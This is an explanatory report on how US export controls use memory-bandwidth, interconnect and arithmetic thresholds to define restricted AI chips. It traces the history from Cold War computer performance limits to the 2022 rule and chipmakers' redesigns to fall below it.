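# Memory Bandwidth and Packaging Thresholds in AI Chip Export Controls: How They Are Set and How Chip Designs Get Around Them

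## How memory and packaging limit an AI chip, and how an export rule describes one

The United States restricts exports of its most capable AI chips to China and to other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, mostly uses technical thresholds rather than product names, and a chip that reaches them needs an export licence. Since 2022 the thresholds have covered arithmetic speed, arithmetic speed per square millimetre of silicon, the rate of data transfer between chips, transistor counts and the speed of the attached memory. Several times, chip companies have released products that fall just below a threshold, and BIS has then changed the threshold or added one for a different quantity.

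These quantities are not interchangeable. A chip can lose most of its arithmetic speed and still answer one user's question as fast as before, while slower memory can make it much slower at the same task even if its arithmetic speed is unchanged.

### The parts inside the package

An AI chip is a package holding several pieces of silicon, called dies. The largest is usually the processor die, which carries the arithmetic circuits. It can measure at most 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) explains that designers who want more circuitry than fits in that area have to join several dies. In a typical graphics processor (GPU), the processor die has only tens of megabytes of its own memory. A large language model takes up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so it has to be stored in DRAM, the standard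 working memory of computers, which manufacturers make on separate dies.

In an ordinary server, DRAM comes on modules that plug into the motherboard, and each module exchanges data with the processor over 64 lines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses shorter connections, and many more of them. A memory maker stacks up to sixteen DRAM dies, connects them with vertical wires that run through the silicon (through-silicon vias), and sets the stack on a base die that handles traffic with the processor. Each DRAM die connects to only a share of the data lines, so the stack works as many independent channels at once, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes. The stack sits right beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry.

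Engineers call this joining of dies advanced packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that also makes Nvidia's processor dies, uses a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* put TSMC's share of the world's CoWoS capacity at about 90% in December 2024. Intel's alternative, EMIB, avoids the cost of a large interposer by embedding small silicon bridges in the base of the package only where two dies must exchange data.

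SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, a foundry makes the processor, and a packaging plant joins them near the end of production. A government can therefore control the memory stack as a separate good before it is built into a chip, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) points out. But the boundary between memory and processor is becoming less clear. In HBM4, the newest generation, manufacturers make the stack's base die with a process meant for logic circuits, so it can hold computing circuits too.

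The largest models do not fit on one chip, so packages also need links to each other. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with chips outside its own package. Export rules have treated it separately from memory bandwidth.

### Bandwidth is width times speed

The bandwidth of a memory stack is the number of its data lines multiplied by the rate of each line. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 lines, each carrying up to 6.4 gigabits per second. That makes 6,554 gigabits per second or, at eight bits to the byte, 819 gigabytes per second (GB/s). *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists the same figure in a table of six HBM generations, which starts at 128 GB/s in 2013. The HBM4 specification, published in April 2025 by JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, doubles the number of lines to 2,048 and runs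 each at up to 8 gigabits per second, which comes to 2,048 GB/s per stack.

GDDR, the memory used in gaming graphics cards, has fewer data lines than HBM but runs each one faster. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card with GDDR6, has a 384-bit bus running at 18 gigabits per second per line, which gives it 864 GB/s of bandwidth. Each line is almost three times as fast as an HBM3 line, but the card has only slightly more bandwidth than one HBM3 stack. GDDR chips are cheaper to use because they sit on the circuit board around the processor and need no interposer. A rule that counted only memory inside the package would not cover them, but the 2026 term "total DRAM bandwidth" covers memory both in the package and on the board.

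A chip's memory bandwidth is the sum of the bandwidths of its stacks. Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2022 and 2023, uses five HBM3 stacks, which at full speed would give about 4,100 GB/s. The common version has 3,350 GB/s (Chen, 2026, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*) because Nvidia runs the lines below their maximum rate. A manufacturer can thus reduce a chip's bandwidth quite late, by leaving out a stack or slowing the lines, without changing the processor die.

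### The roofline

Whether extra bandwidth makes a program faster depends on how much arithmetic the program does with each byte it fetches. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, turned this into a rule of thumb in 2008 that hardware engineers still use. They count operations per byte of DRAM traffic, a ratio that most later writers call arithmetic intensity, and bound the speed of any program like this:

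attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

One of the test machines, a server with AMD Opteron processors, could do 17.6 billion operations per second and fetch 15 GB/s. A program that performs half an operation per byte cannot exceed 7.5 billion operations per second on it, however good the code. On a graph, the formula is a sloping line that meets a flat one, like the outline of a roof, which is why it is called the roofline model. The point where the lines meet, called the ridge point, shows how many operations per byte a program needs before the arithmetic circuits can run at full speed. Programs to the left of it are memory-bound, and programs to the right are compute-bound.

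The ridge for that Opteron was a little above 1 operation per byte. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* that it is 214 for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with 3.9 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth and 835 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *LatentMoE* (2026) puts it at about 1,250 for Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. Some of that rise comes from narrower number formats, which make each operation simpler, but much of it comes from arithmetic speed growing faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson note that between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold.

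### Why reading a prompt and writing an answer differ

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. Running the trained model is called inference and has two phases. The processor first reads the user's prompt (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode). A token is a word or part of a word.

Memory bandwidth limits decode. To produce a token, the processor does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight. If each weight takes 16 bits, that is two operations for two bytes, or one operation per byte, but the chip would have to do 214 operations per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity. It therefore uses less than half a percent of that capacity. Each token depends on the one before, so the processor cannot work on both in the same pass and has to fetch all the weights again for each new token.

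The whole prompt, by contrast, is known from the start, so the processor can fetch a weight once and apply it to every token. A 1,000-token prompt therefore yields around 1,000 operations per byte, well past the ridge.

Siavashi and colleagues measured this difference by profiling four open models of 8 to 32 billion weights on an H100 NVL. In the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work, the chip's compute throughput was 92% of its peak during prefill. During decode with one to eight requests at a time, compute throughput was 7.9% of its peak, while the memory system ran at about 64%. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode in the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times more bytes per operation than prefill does.

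However, prefill is not always compute-bound. *SPAD* (2025), which models chips specialised for each phase, finds that very short prompts (64 tokens, say) and very long ones both shift prefill towards the memory limit. Siavashi and colleagues found that compute throughput averages 23% of peak when the server has kept its work on the earlier part of a conversation and has only a short new message to process, a case that matters for chat services. In the smallest case they measured, prefill looks much like decode.

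### One model on three chips

A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, and a chip serving a single user with a short prompt must read all 70 GB once for every token. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, a limit that BIS used in 2025, needs 50 milliseconds for each read, so it can produce at most 20 tokens per second. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under the October 2023 thresholds, has 4,000 GB/s, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds and can produce at most 57 tokens per second. Nvidia's H200, with 4,800 GB/s, can produce at most 69 tokens per second.

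Generating 57 tokens per second uses little of the H100's arithmetic capacity. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the total is about 8 trillion per second, around 1% of the chip's 16-bit peak. A rule that cut the chip's arithmetic speed by four fifths would not slow this user's output. IFP, a Washington think tank that argued for tighter controls in 2025, put the H20 at 20% faster than the H100 in inference, which almost exactly matches its lead in memory bandwidth.

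These figures are ceilings, and real systems can run far below them. Chen timed single-user decode for three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. One of them reached 81% of the speed that the bandwidth allows on Nvidia's small L4 card (300 GB/s), but only 27% on the H100. Chen attributes the shortfall to a fixed delay each time the host computer starts a new step on the GPU, which takes up a larger share of the time when the memory is fast. This delay can explain only part of the shortfall, because removing most of it made the H100 1.26 times faster, and reaching the ceiling would have required a speedup of almost four times. A 70-billion-weight model should come nearer its ceiling, since each step takes longer and fixed delays matter less, but 20% more bandwidth may still produce less than 20% more tokens per second.

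A buyer can also make up for low memory bandwidth by using more chips. In a simple formula from *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), each chip reads only its share of the model's weights, and the chips then lose some time exchanging results in every layer. Eight of the 1,400 GB/s chips together read the 70 GB in 6.3 milliseconds. With Erdil's estimate of communication delay, and 80 layers as in Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama models, the exchanges add about 1.2 milliseconds. The result is about 135 tokens per second, twice what a single H200 can do, but it takes eight chips and the links between them. The formula assumes links of unlimited capacity, so it overstates the cluster's speed. Even so, a limit on each chip's memory bandwidth partly just raises buyers' costs, because they can recover the lost speed with more chips if the links are good.

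### Many users, long conversations and experts

Companies that serve models seldom run them for one person at a time. They collect requests into a batch and process the next token of each together, so that one pass through the weights serves everybody. For a short conversation on a single chip, Erdil writes the time per token as:

the greater of (bytes per weight × weights ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × weights × users ÷ arithmetic rate)

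Up to a certain number of users, adding another takes no extra time. That limit, where the two terms are equal, is 214 users on the H100 NVL and 43 on a chip with the same bandwidth but a fifth of the arithmetic performance. An arithmetic threshold does matter here, because the weaker chip serves fewer users at the same speed, which raises the cost of every token.

The formula leaves out something that each user brings along. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every token, the model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, the key-value or attention cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one user at 16 bits as

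2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes

where the heads are the parallel units of the attention mechanism, through which the model relates each token to earlier ones. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights this comes to 1.3 GB at 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. The processor reads the cache again for every new token and, unlike the weights, cannot share it among users with different conversations. Adding the cache to the 70 GB of weights gives these ceilings:

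| Memory bandwidth | One user, short prompt | One user, 128,000 tokens of context | 32 users, 4,000 tokens each (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 GB/s | 20 tokens/s | 12 tokens/s | about 400 tokens/s |
| 4,000 GB/s | 57 tokens/s | 35 tokens/s | about 1,130 tokens/s |
| 4,800 GB/s | 69 tokens/s | 43 tokens/s | about 1,360 tokens/s |

The two right-hand columns both involve 113 GB of data, more than many single chips can hold. The last column also assumes that each chip can do enough arithmetic, which in the bottom row means close to 200 trillion operations per second. As long as arithmetic isn't the limit, batching multiplies the output about twentyfold on every chip, so the chip with more bandwidth stays ahead by the same ratio.

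Studies disagree on how soon it runs out. *SPAD* finds that large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit, so far that its bandwidth-oriented decode chips fall behind a simulated H100 at 256 requests. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) measured a real H100 and concluded that decode stays memory-bound even in the largest batches that fit. Going from 1 request to 256 raised one model's output only 34-fold, and in every model tested the attention step spent over half its cycles waiting for data. The models were small, and some used an old form of attention that keeps a large cache, so the result probably overstates the problem for current designs. Newer methods shrink the cache considerably; Patel and Singh say the one in DeepSeek's models shrinks it about tenfold.

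Siavashi and colleagues suggest how to reconcile the two findings. When they raised the batch for a 14-billion-weight model from 1 to 32, with long contexts, measured utilisation for the matrix multiplications rose from about 12% to 72%, while attention grew from a tenth of the running time to half. Batching relieves the memory limit on work that uses shared weights, but not on work that uses each request's private cache. A service with short conversations will therefore reach the arithmetic limit well before one whose users load whole books or code repositories.

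Mixture-of-experts models complicate this again. They divide much of the network into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Mixtral, an early open example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token. With a single user, the chip has far less to read, although the whole model still has to fit in memory. In a batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chip reads most of the model and applies each part to only a handful of tokens. *Sieve* (2026) reports that Mixtral has almost no memory-bound experts at batch sizes of 64 or more, while in two newer models just over half are still memory-bound at 256. In an example from *LatentMoE*, each expert would need about 1,400 tokens at once to keep a GB200 busy, but services that must answer quickly supply only a few hundred. Changes in model design since Mixtral have made bandwidth more valuable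 at batch sizes where arithmetic used to be the limit.

### What an export control consists of

BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and usually a technical description. Advanced computing chips fall under ECCN 3A090, where paragraphs a and b describe processors and paragraph c describes HBM. An exporter compares a product with the description and looks up the destination to determine whether the sale needs a licence. Country Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

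How restrictive a licence requirement is depends on the review policy that BIS attaches to it. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts. The difference can be worth billions of dollars, even if no technical threshold changes. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The H200 still needed a licence, but its maker had a real prospect of getting one. The change applied only to shipments from the United States. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), applications to send the same chips to China from a third country, or to transfer them within China, still face a presumption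 of denial.

Taiwan makes most of the processors and South Korea most of the memory, but BIS can regulate shipments between foreign countries through foreign direct product rules. These extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American software or technology, and chip factories everywhere outside China depend on both. A December 2024 version goes further for chipmaking equipment, covering any machine that contains a chip made with US technology. According to AI Frontiers, that is enough to cover the entire non-Chinese supply chain. However, the rule exempts companies based in Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries with similar controls of their own.

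BIS can also change its rules quickly. Most American agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it takes effect, but Congress released BIS from this duty in the 2018 export control law. With two exceptions, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for export controls exempts the agency's work from the general statute on rulemaking, including the chapter under which companies normally challenge agency decisions in court. The President must still notify two congressional committees before the rules are amended and explain the reasons, according to LegalFix's copy of the section. BIS often invites comments anyway, on rules that are already in force. The January 2026 revision took effect the day it was published.

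BIS can require a single company to get a licence for particular exports without issuing a rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. Other exporters may learn of the letter only from the press.

### Why the rules use specifications

BIS is free to define the chips it controls by something other than their technical specifications. It could name products, but a manufacturer can rename or slightly alter a product in weeks. It could cap benchmark scores, which would at least measure what people want from a chip. It could also forbid certain uses without restricting the hardware.

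The drawback of benchmarks is that they measure software as well as hardware. Chen ran one 7-billion-weight model on one L4 card with several software packages. At 16 bits, a token took 62 milliseconds. Compressing the weights to 4 bits should have made that nearly four times faster, but one popular package cut the time to 45 milliseconds and another to 17. An exporter could honestly report the 45-millisecond result, and the customer could then make the card 2.6 times faster by installing different software. Readings from inside the chip are no safer as a legal standard. When Siavashi and colleagues measured the H100 as 72% busy, half of the rows it was processing in each block were padding.

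Some rules do restrict how chips are used. One forbids exporting many chips to D:5 countries if the exporter knows, or has reason to believe, that they will go into a supercomputer above a certain size. IFP's attempt to apply this rule shows how much inference it requires. Three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. IFP calculated that, to stay under the supercomputer limit, they would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than about 2,700 in each. IFP reasonably found this implausible, but its conclusion depends on inferring the buyers' plans. A salesperson or customs officer can do little with such an inference, and the chips may change hands after delivery.

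Memory bandwidth and peak arithmetic rate, by contrast, follow from the chip's design, so an exporter can calculate them from the data sheet before the first sale and an outside laboratory can check them. The January 2026 policy relies on such checks. BIS (2026) made independent testing in the United States, to verify a chip's performance and security, one of the conditions for a licence. The drawback is that chip designers can do the same calculation, reduce the one quantity that BIS measures, and use the silicon, power or money saved to improve another.

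## Computer performance thresholds before 2022

Western governments restricted computer exports long before anyone made AI chips. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee to coordinate their limits on exports to the Eastern bloc. For most of the Cold War, American officials needed no performance threshold, because nearly every computer bound for a communist country required the Commerce Department's approval. Personal computers made that unworkable. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how factories around the world were making millions of small machines that nobody could track. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped trying to control the simplest computers, so it needed a way to distinguish them from the ones it still wanted to control.

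Under a 1984 accord, the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they listed by name, and added any new machine that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. They never published the terms, and manufacturers came to think the decisions were arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

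### Composite Theoretical Performance

The unit comes from a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which CoCom adopted in June 1990. An exporter took the highest rate at which a processor could do arithmetic and adjusted it for the length of the numbers:

performance of one processor = operations per second × (1/3 + bits per number ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation thus counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. If the computer had several processors, the exporter added them up at a discount:

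CTP = fastest processor + c × each further processor

In this simplified form, c was 0.75 for processors that shared a memory and could be lower for processors that exchanged data over separate links. The formula did not otherwise account for data movement, so long waits for memory did not lower a processor's score.

Officials accepted this because they wanted a rating that anyone could compute. According to BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the rating had to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for each computer. Today's thresholds for AI chips follow much the same reasoning.

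### Choosing the number

Regulators had to choose the performance limit separately from the formula used to rank computers. By 1993, the limit of 195 MTOPS already covered desktop workstations. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics that February, an employee asked him to lift it because the company's workstations now exceeded the official level for a supercomputer. The administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS but settled for 1,500 after talks with Japan. The Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS, put the increase into effect with *Computers* (1994).

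Goodman and colleagues tried to derive the next threshold from evidence rather than leave officials to negotiate it. They started from three premises: some problems that are very important to national security require a powerful computer, some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on those problems, and powerful computers have features that let governments control them. If either of the first two premises is false, a control has no purpose, and if the third is false, it has no effect.

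These premises confine the threshold to a range. The lower limit is the performance of the best computer that a country of concern can get despite export controls, either by building it or by buying a model that no government can track. How hard a model is to control depends on its size, the number of units sold, the number of makers and dealers, and whether a buyer can add processors later. The upper limit is the least computing power the country would need for the military work in question, since a higher threshold would allow the export of computers that can do that work.

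In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower limit for a threshold at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of research and design applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. This left room for a threshold, but they expected the lower limit to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, above the starting point of the research applications, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. An existing application's needs do not rise over time, and better algorithms let it run on less hardware, so the gap closes unless new and more demanding military uses appear.

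Within the range, a cautious government sets the threshold near the bottom to control as much as it can. A government more concerned about its exporters can set it higher, provided the computers this leaves uncontrolled have many ordinary sales and few military applications. The study recommended a review at least every twelve months in both cases.

In January 1996 the administration set the limit at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), criticised the Stanford study in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO objected that the study lacked evidence that computers at this level were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern would use them. Both points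 have some force. Goodman and colleagues had about three months to do the study, and they admitted that controllability is partly a matter of judgement and that their data on applications were poor. But their forecast held up well. By early 2001 the industry expected to be selling ordinary eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS.

### Foreign availability and clusters

Export controls have long had to pass a test of foreign availability, because withholding a product achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. A November 1997 law applied this test to every change in the computer threshold. It required the President to report to Congress on whether comparable computers were available abroad, which military uses the new level would permit, and how those uses would affect American security.

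In practice, officials asked the industry which processors it would be mass-producing six months later and set the threshold a little above the performance of computers built from them. In August 2000, they set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS based on a 26,000 MTOPS machine. These decisions rested on the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which no law or regulation defined. Military uses received less attention. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit, but the President's report discussed only 22 of them.

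Forecasts could also be wrong. In January 2002 the President announced an increase in the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, based on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would become widely available. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, only one of the ten companies that GAO's auditors surveyed, Unisys, had such a system. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis to justify the increase.

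The larger problem was that the test applied to one computer at a time. By 1999 researchers had linked ordinary machines into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President announced in 2000. According to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis cited by GAO, linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The software was widely available, and a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective.

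Clusters were not full substitutes. The laboratory estimated that they performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and they took a lot of labour to run. Specialists also told GAO that some programs might not divide into parts that separate machines could work on at once. A limit on single computers could still matter for any military program of that kind.

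GAO also criticised MTOPS itself, because the score depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out memory access times and the speed of the internal connections. An expert group had found in 1997 that actual performance could differ from the score by a factor of two. GAO collected twelve alternatives. In one of them, the director of a Defense Department computing programme described a plan, still under discussion, to control computers by the bandwidth between processor and main memory, which is close to what BIS would do with AI chips 25 years later. The plan was meant to separate traditional supercomputers, which needed high bandwidth and sold perhaps 300 units a year, from commodity machines.

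### Adjusted Peak Performance

The plan did not survive. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that formulas with memory or interconnect bandwidth either raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. BIS instead adopted Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which is simpler than its predecessor:

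APP = the sum, over all processors, of weight × 64-bit floating-point operations per second

APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. BIS based the weights on the share of peak speed that each kind of computer reached on real programs. Vector supercomputers owed part of their efficiency to fast memory, so their higher weight gave bandwidth some indirect influence on the score. But the weight depends only on the type of processor, so doubling or halving a computer's memory bandwidth would not change its APP.

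In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of 40 states that had replaced CoCom, agreed on a limit of 0.75 WT. This allowed ordinary computers up to 2.5 trillion operations per second and vector computers up to 0.83 trillion. BIS justified the level partly by foreign availability, citing Chinese clusters of commodity machines that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the accompanying report to Congress again did not meet the law's requirements.

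APP mostly excludes clusters. If a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand connects the servers, only the fastest server counts, but all the processors count if the manufacturer uses its own high-performance network. BIS's guide gives an example of each case using the same 2.6 GHz AMD processor. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of them scores 1.6 WT, about twice the limit. The same 1,024 processors in four-processor servers on an Ethernet network score 0.006 WT, and adding more of these servers would not raise the score. The Cray's score is therefore 256 times higher, while Livermore's estimate suggests only a threefold gap for a good cluster. This makes APP a poor measure of computing power, but it limited the rule to machines whose sale a government could hope to track.

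The formula also excludes arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. CTP had included it, and BIS found that this overstated the scientific value of cheap processors by up to a factor of two, because they had gained fast short-number instructions for sound and video. The exclusion was reasonable for weapons simulation. However, AI models do most of their arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer, so a chip built only for them could have an APP of zero at any speed. Total processing performance, the later measure for AI chips, includes short-number arithmetic again.

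The limits for countries such as China rose as follows:

| Date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS (definition of a supercomputer) |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS (same definition) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT, under the new formula |
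| September 2017 | 16 WT, up from 12.5 |
| March 2023 | 70 WT, up from 29 |

The MTOPS limit grew almost a thousandfold in under eleven years. A single mass-market processor expected in late 2000, at 6,100 MTOPS, had four times the performance that defined a supercomputer in 1994. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them, but the government kept raising them one decision at a time. WorldECR (2017) reported the increase to 16 WT. BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains the increase to 70 WT with the familiar reason that ordinary 32-processor database servers were approaching the old limit. BIS expected no change in the number of licence applications. By then the threshold was following the market and restricted little that most manufacturers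 wanted to sell.

### How far the old lessons apply to AI chips

Clustering weakens a limit on each AI chip much as it weakened the limit on each computer, because a buyer with good links can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The choice of metric causes similar problems. MTOPS overrated cheap processors that did fast arithmetic on short numbers, and APP would miss a fast AI chip altogether, because each formula reflected the computers and military programs its designers had in mind.

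Fewer companies supply HBM and advanced packaging than supplied computers in the 1990s. Dozens of independent companies made personal computers then, and officials told GAO that controlling network equipment would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" because so many countries produced it. HBM and advanced packaging come from a handful of companies. A server that sold well in 2000 was hard to control because it sold well, so it pushed up the bottom of the range. A popular AI chip need not have this effect, since its maker still depends on the same few suppliers. The bottom of the range now depends mostly on what China can produce itself and what it can obtain by smuggling. BIS should therefore be able to leave a threshold in place for longer than its predecessors could.

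On the other factors in the 1995 framework, AI chips are harder to control because they are small, easy to resell and sold in very large numbers, whereas the makers of traditional supercomputers had a few hundred customers a year. Foreign availability also depends partly on quantity, because a country that can make a few thousand good chips has not replaced imports of a million.

The top of the range is harder to apply to AI chips. Goodman and colleagues could ask engineers for the least powerful computer on which they would design a fighter aircraft. AI has few such minimums, because each additional chip lets its owner serve more users or train a somewhat larger model. A list of military applications therefore gives little guidance on where to set the performance limit for a single chip.

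Regulators can limit interconnection more easily now than they could in 2000, when buyers linked computers with network cards and switches from many suppliers. The fastest links between AI chips run through circuits on the chips themselves, so a rule about the chip can limit them. BIS issued such a rule in October 2022.

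## October 2022: arithmetic speed combined with chip-to-chip bandwidth

In late August 2022, Nvidia and AMD announced that they now needed licences to sell their most advanced data-centre chips, including Nvidia's A100, to China. On October 7, BIS issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It created ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips, required a licence to send them to China starting October 21, and set a presumption of denial for most licence applications.

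In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022), the official responsible for the rule, gave it two aims that are in tension. The United States had once been content to stay somewhat ahead in advanced chips, but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible." It also wanted to affect ordinary trade as little as possible, so BIS had written the chip threshold to cover only the most advanced products.

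### The two tests

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange 600 GB/s or more, over all its inputs and outputs and counting both directions, with integrated circuits "other than volatile memories".
- It had an arithmetic score of 4,800 or more, where score = bits per operation × trillions of operations per second.

A chip scores 4,800 if it can perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a chip handles several number formats, the exporter uses the one with the highest score. The speeds are theoretical maximums, taken from the highest claims in the manufacturer's manuals or brochures. Many AI chips can skip zeros in a matrix, and makers often advertise the doubled speed this allows, but BIS counted only the speed without skipping.

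The chip-to-chip bandwidth test excluded connections to volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. HBM is a type of DRAM, which is volatile, so neither test included memory bandwidth. Nvidia could have doubled a chip's memory bandwidth without changing its legal status.

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. A table in Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest GPU Developer Slashes Headcount Due to U.S. Sanctions* lists 624 trillion operations at 8 bits, which gives the same score. The A100 therefore exceeded the arithmetic threshold by 4%. Its links to other GPUs carry 600 GB/s, exactly the bandwidth threshold, and its connection to the host computer also counts toward the total. BIS almost certainly started from the A100 and chose round numbers that would include it.

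### Why BIS counted the links

Developers train the largest language models on hundreds or thousands of chips. Each chip works on its own part of the model or its own share of the training text, and the chips must repeatedly combine their results before training can continue. If the links between chips are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Reuters, reporting on the rule in 2023, explained the transfer test by saying that slower transfer means more training time.

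A limit on links also addressed the clustering problem that GAO had found in the old computer thresholds.

Requiring both properties kept the rule narrow. 3A090 did not require a licence for gaming cards, which can have high arithmetic scores but have slow links, or for network switches, which move a great deal of data but do little arithmetic. For Iran, Syria and North Korea, the same rule set a much lower threshold, which a chip could meet with either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s of transfer. BIS could use this stricter form because American companies had hardly any chip sales to lose in those countries.

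### The A800 and H800

Nvidia confirmed a replacement for the A100 on November 7, 2022, one month after the rule came out. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, compared the new A800 with the A100 using a Chinese distributor's data sheet and found that chip-to-chip bandwidth had fallen from 600 to 400 GB/s. An analyst who saw the figures thought the A800 looked like a repackaged A100. Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter, so it started either before BIS released the rule or within a few weeks afterward.

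3A090 covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a limit that the customer could remove with software would not have kept a chip outside the control. Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit.

The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed in March 2023. Its links ran at 400 GB/s, compared with the H100's 900, according to a Reuters report in Taipei Times (2023) based on a specification sheet. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its models on H800s, later confirmed the figure. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) mentions one other reduction, in 64-bit arithmetic. AI hardly uses 64-bit numbers, but BIS had a separate rule for supercomputers that measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

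The H800 kept its speed in the shorter number formats. DeepSeek's engineers measured 432 trillion operations per second in training, which they calculated as 43.7% of the chip's 16-bit peak. That implies a peak of about 988 trillion and an arithmetic score near 15,800, more than three times the score at which a chip with faster links needed a licence.

### Biren and the problem of counting

The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so it applied to Chinese designs that TSMC manufactured in Taiwan. Biren, a Shanghai start-up, had presented one such design, the BR100, in August 2022. It joins two processor dies in one package, and AIwire (2022) reported that it could handle 2.3 TB/s of external traffic.

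The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis counted far less in *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*. It gave the BR100 a total of 640 GB/s, with 512 GB/s across eight of Biren's own links and 128 GB/s over a standard connection called CXL. The larger, advertised figure probably includes memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis gives 819 GB/s of memory bandwidth for the single-die version, and twice that plus 640 GB/s is 2,278 GB/s. If the advertised figure does include memory, nearly three quarters of it was bandwidth that BIS had left out.

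The BR100 was still over the limit at 640 GB/s. Biren changed its specifications to seven links, which lowered the total to 448 + 128 = 576 GB/s. TechNode (2022), summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports the same reduction in the total and quotes a Biren engineer as saying "there are several ways" to calculate the transfer rate.

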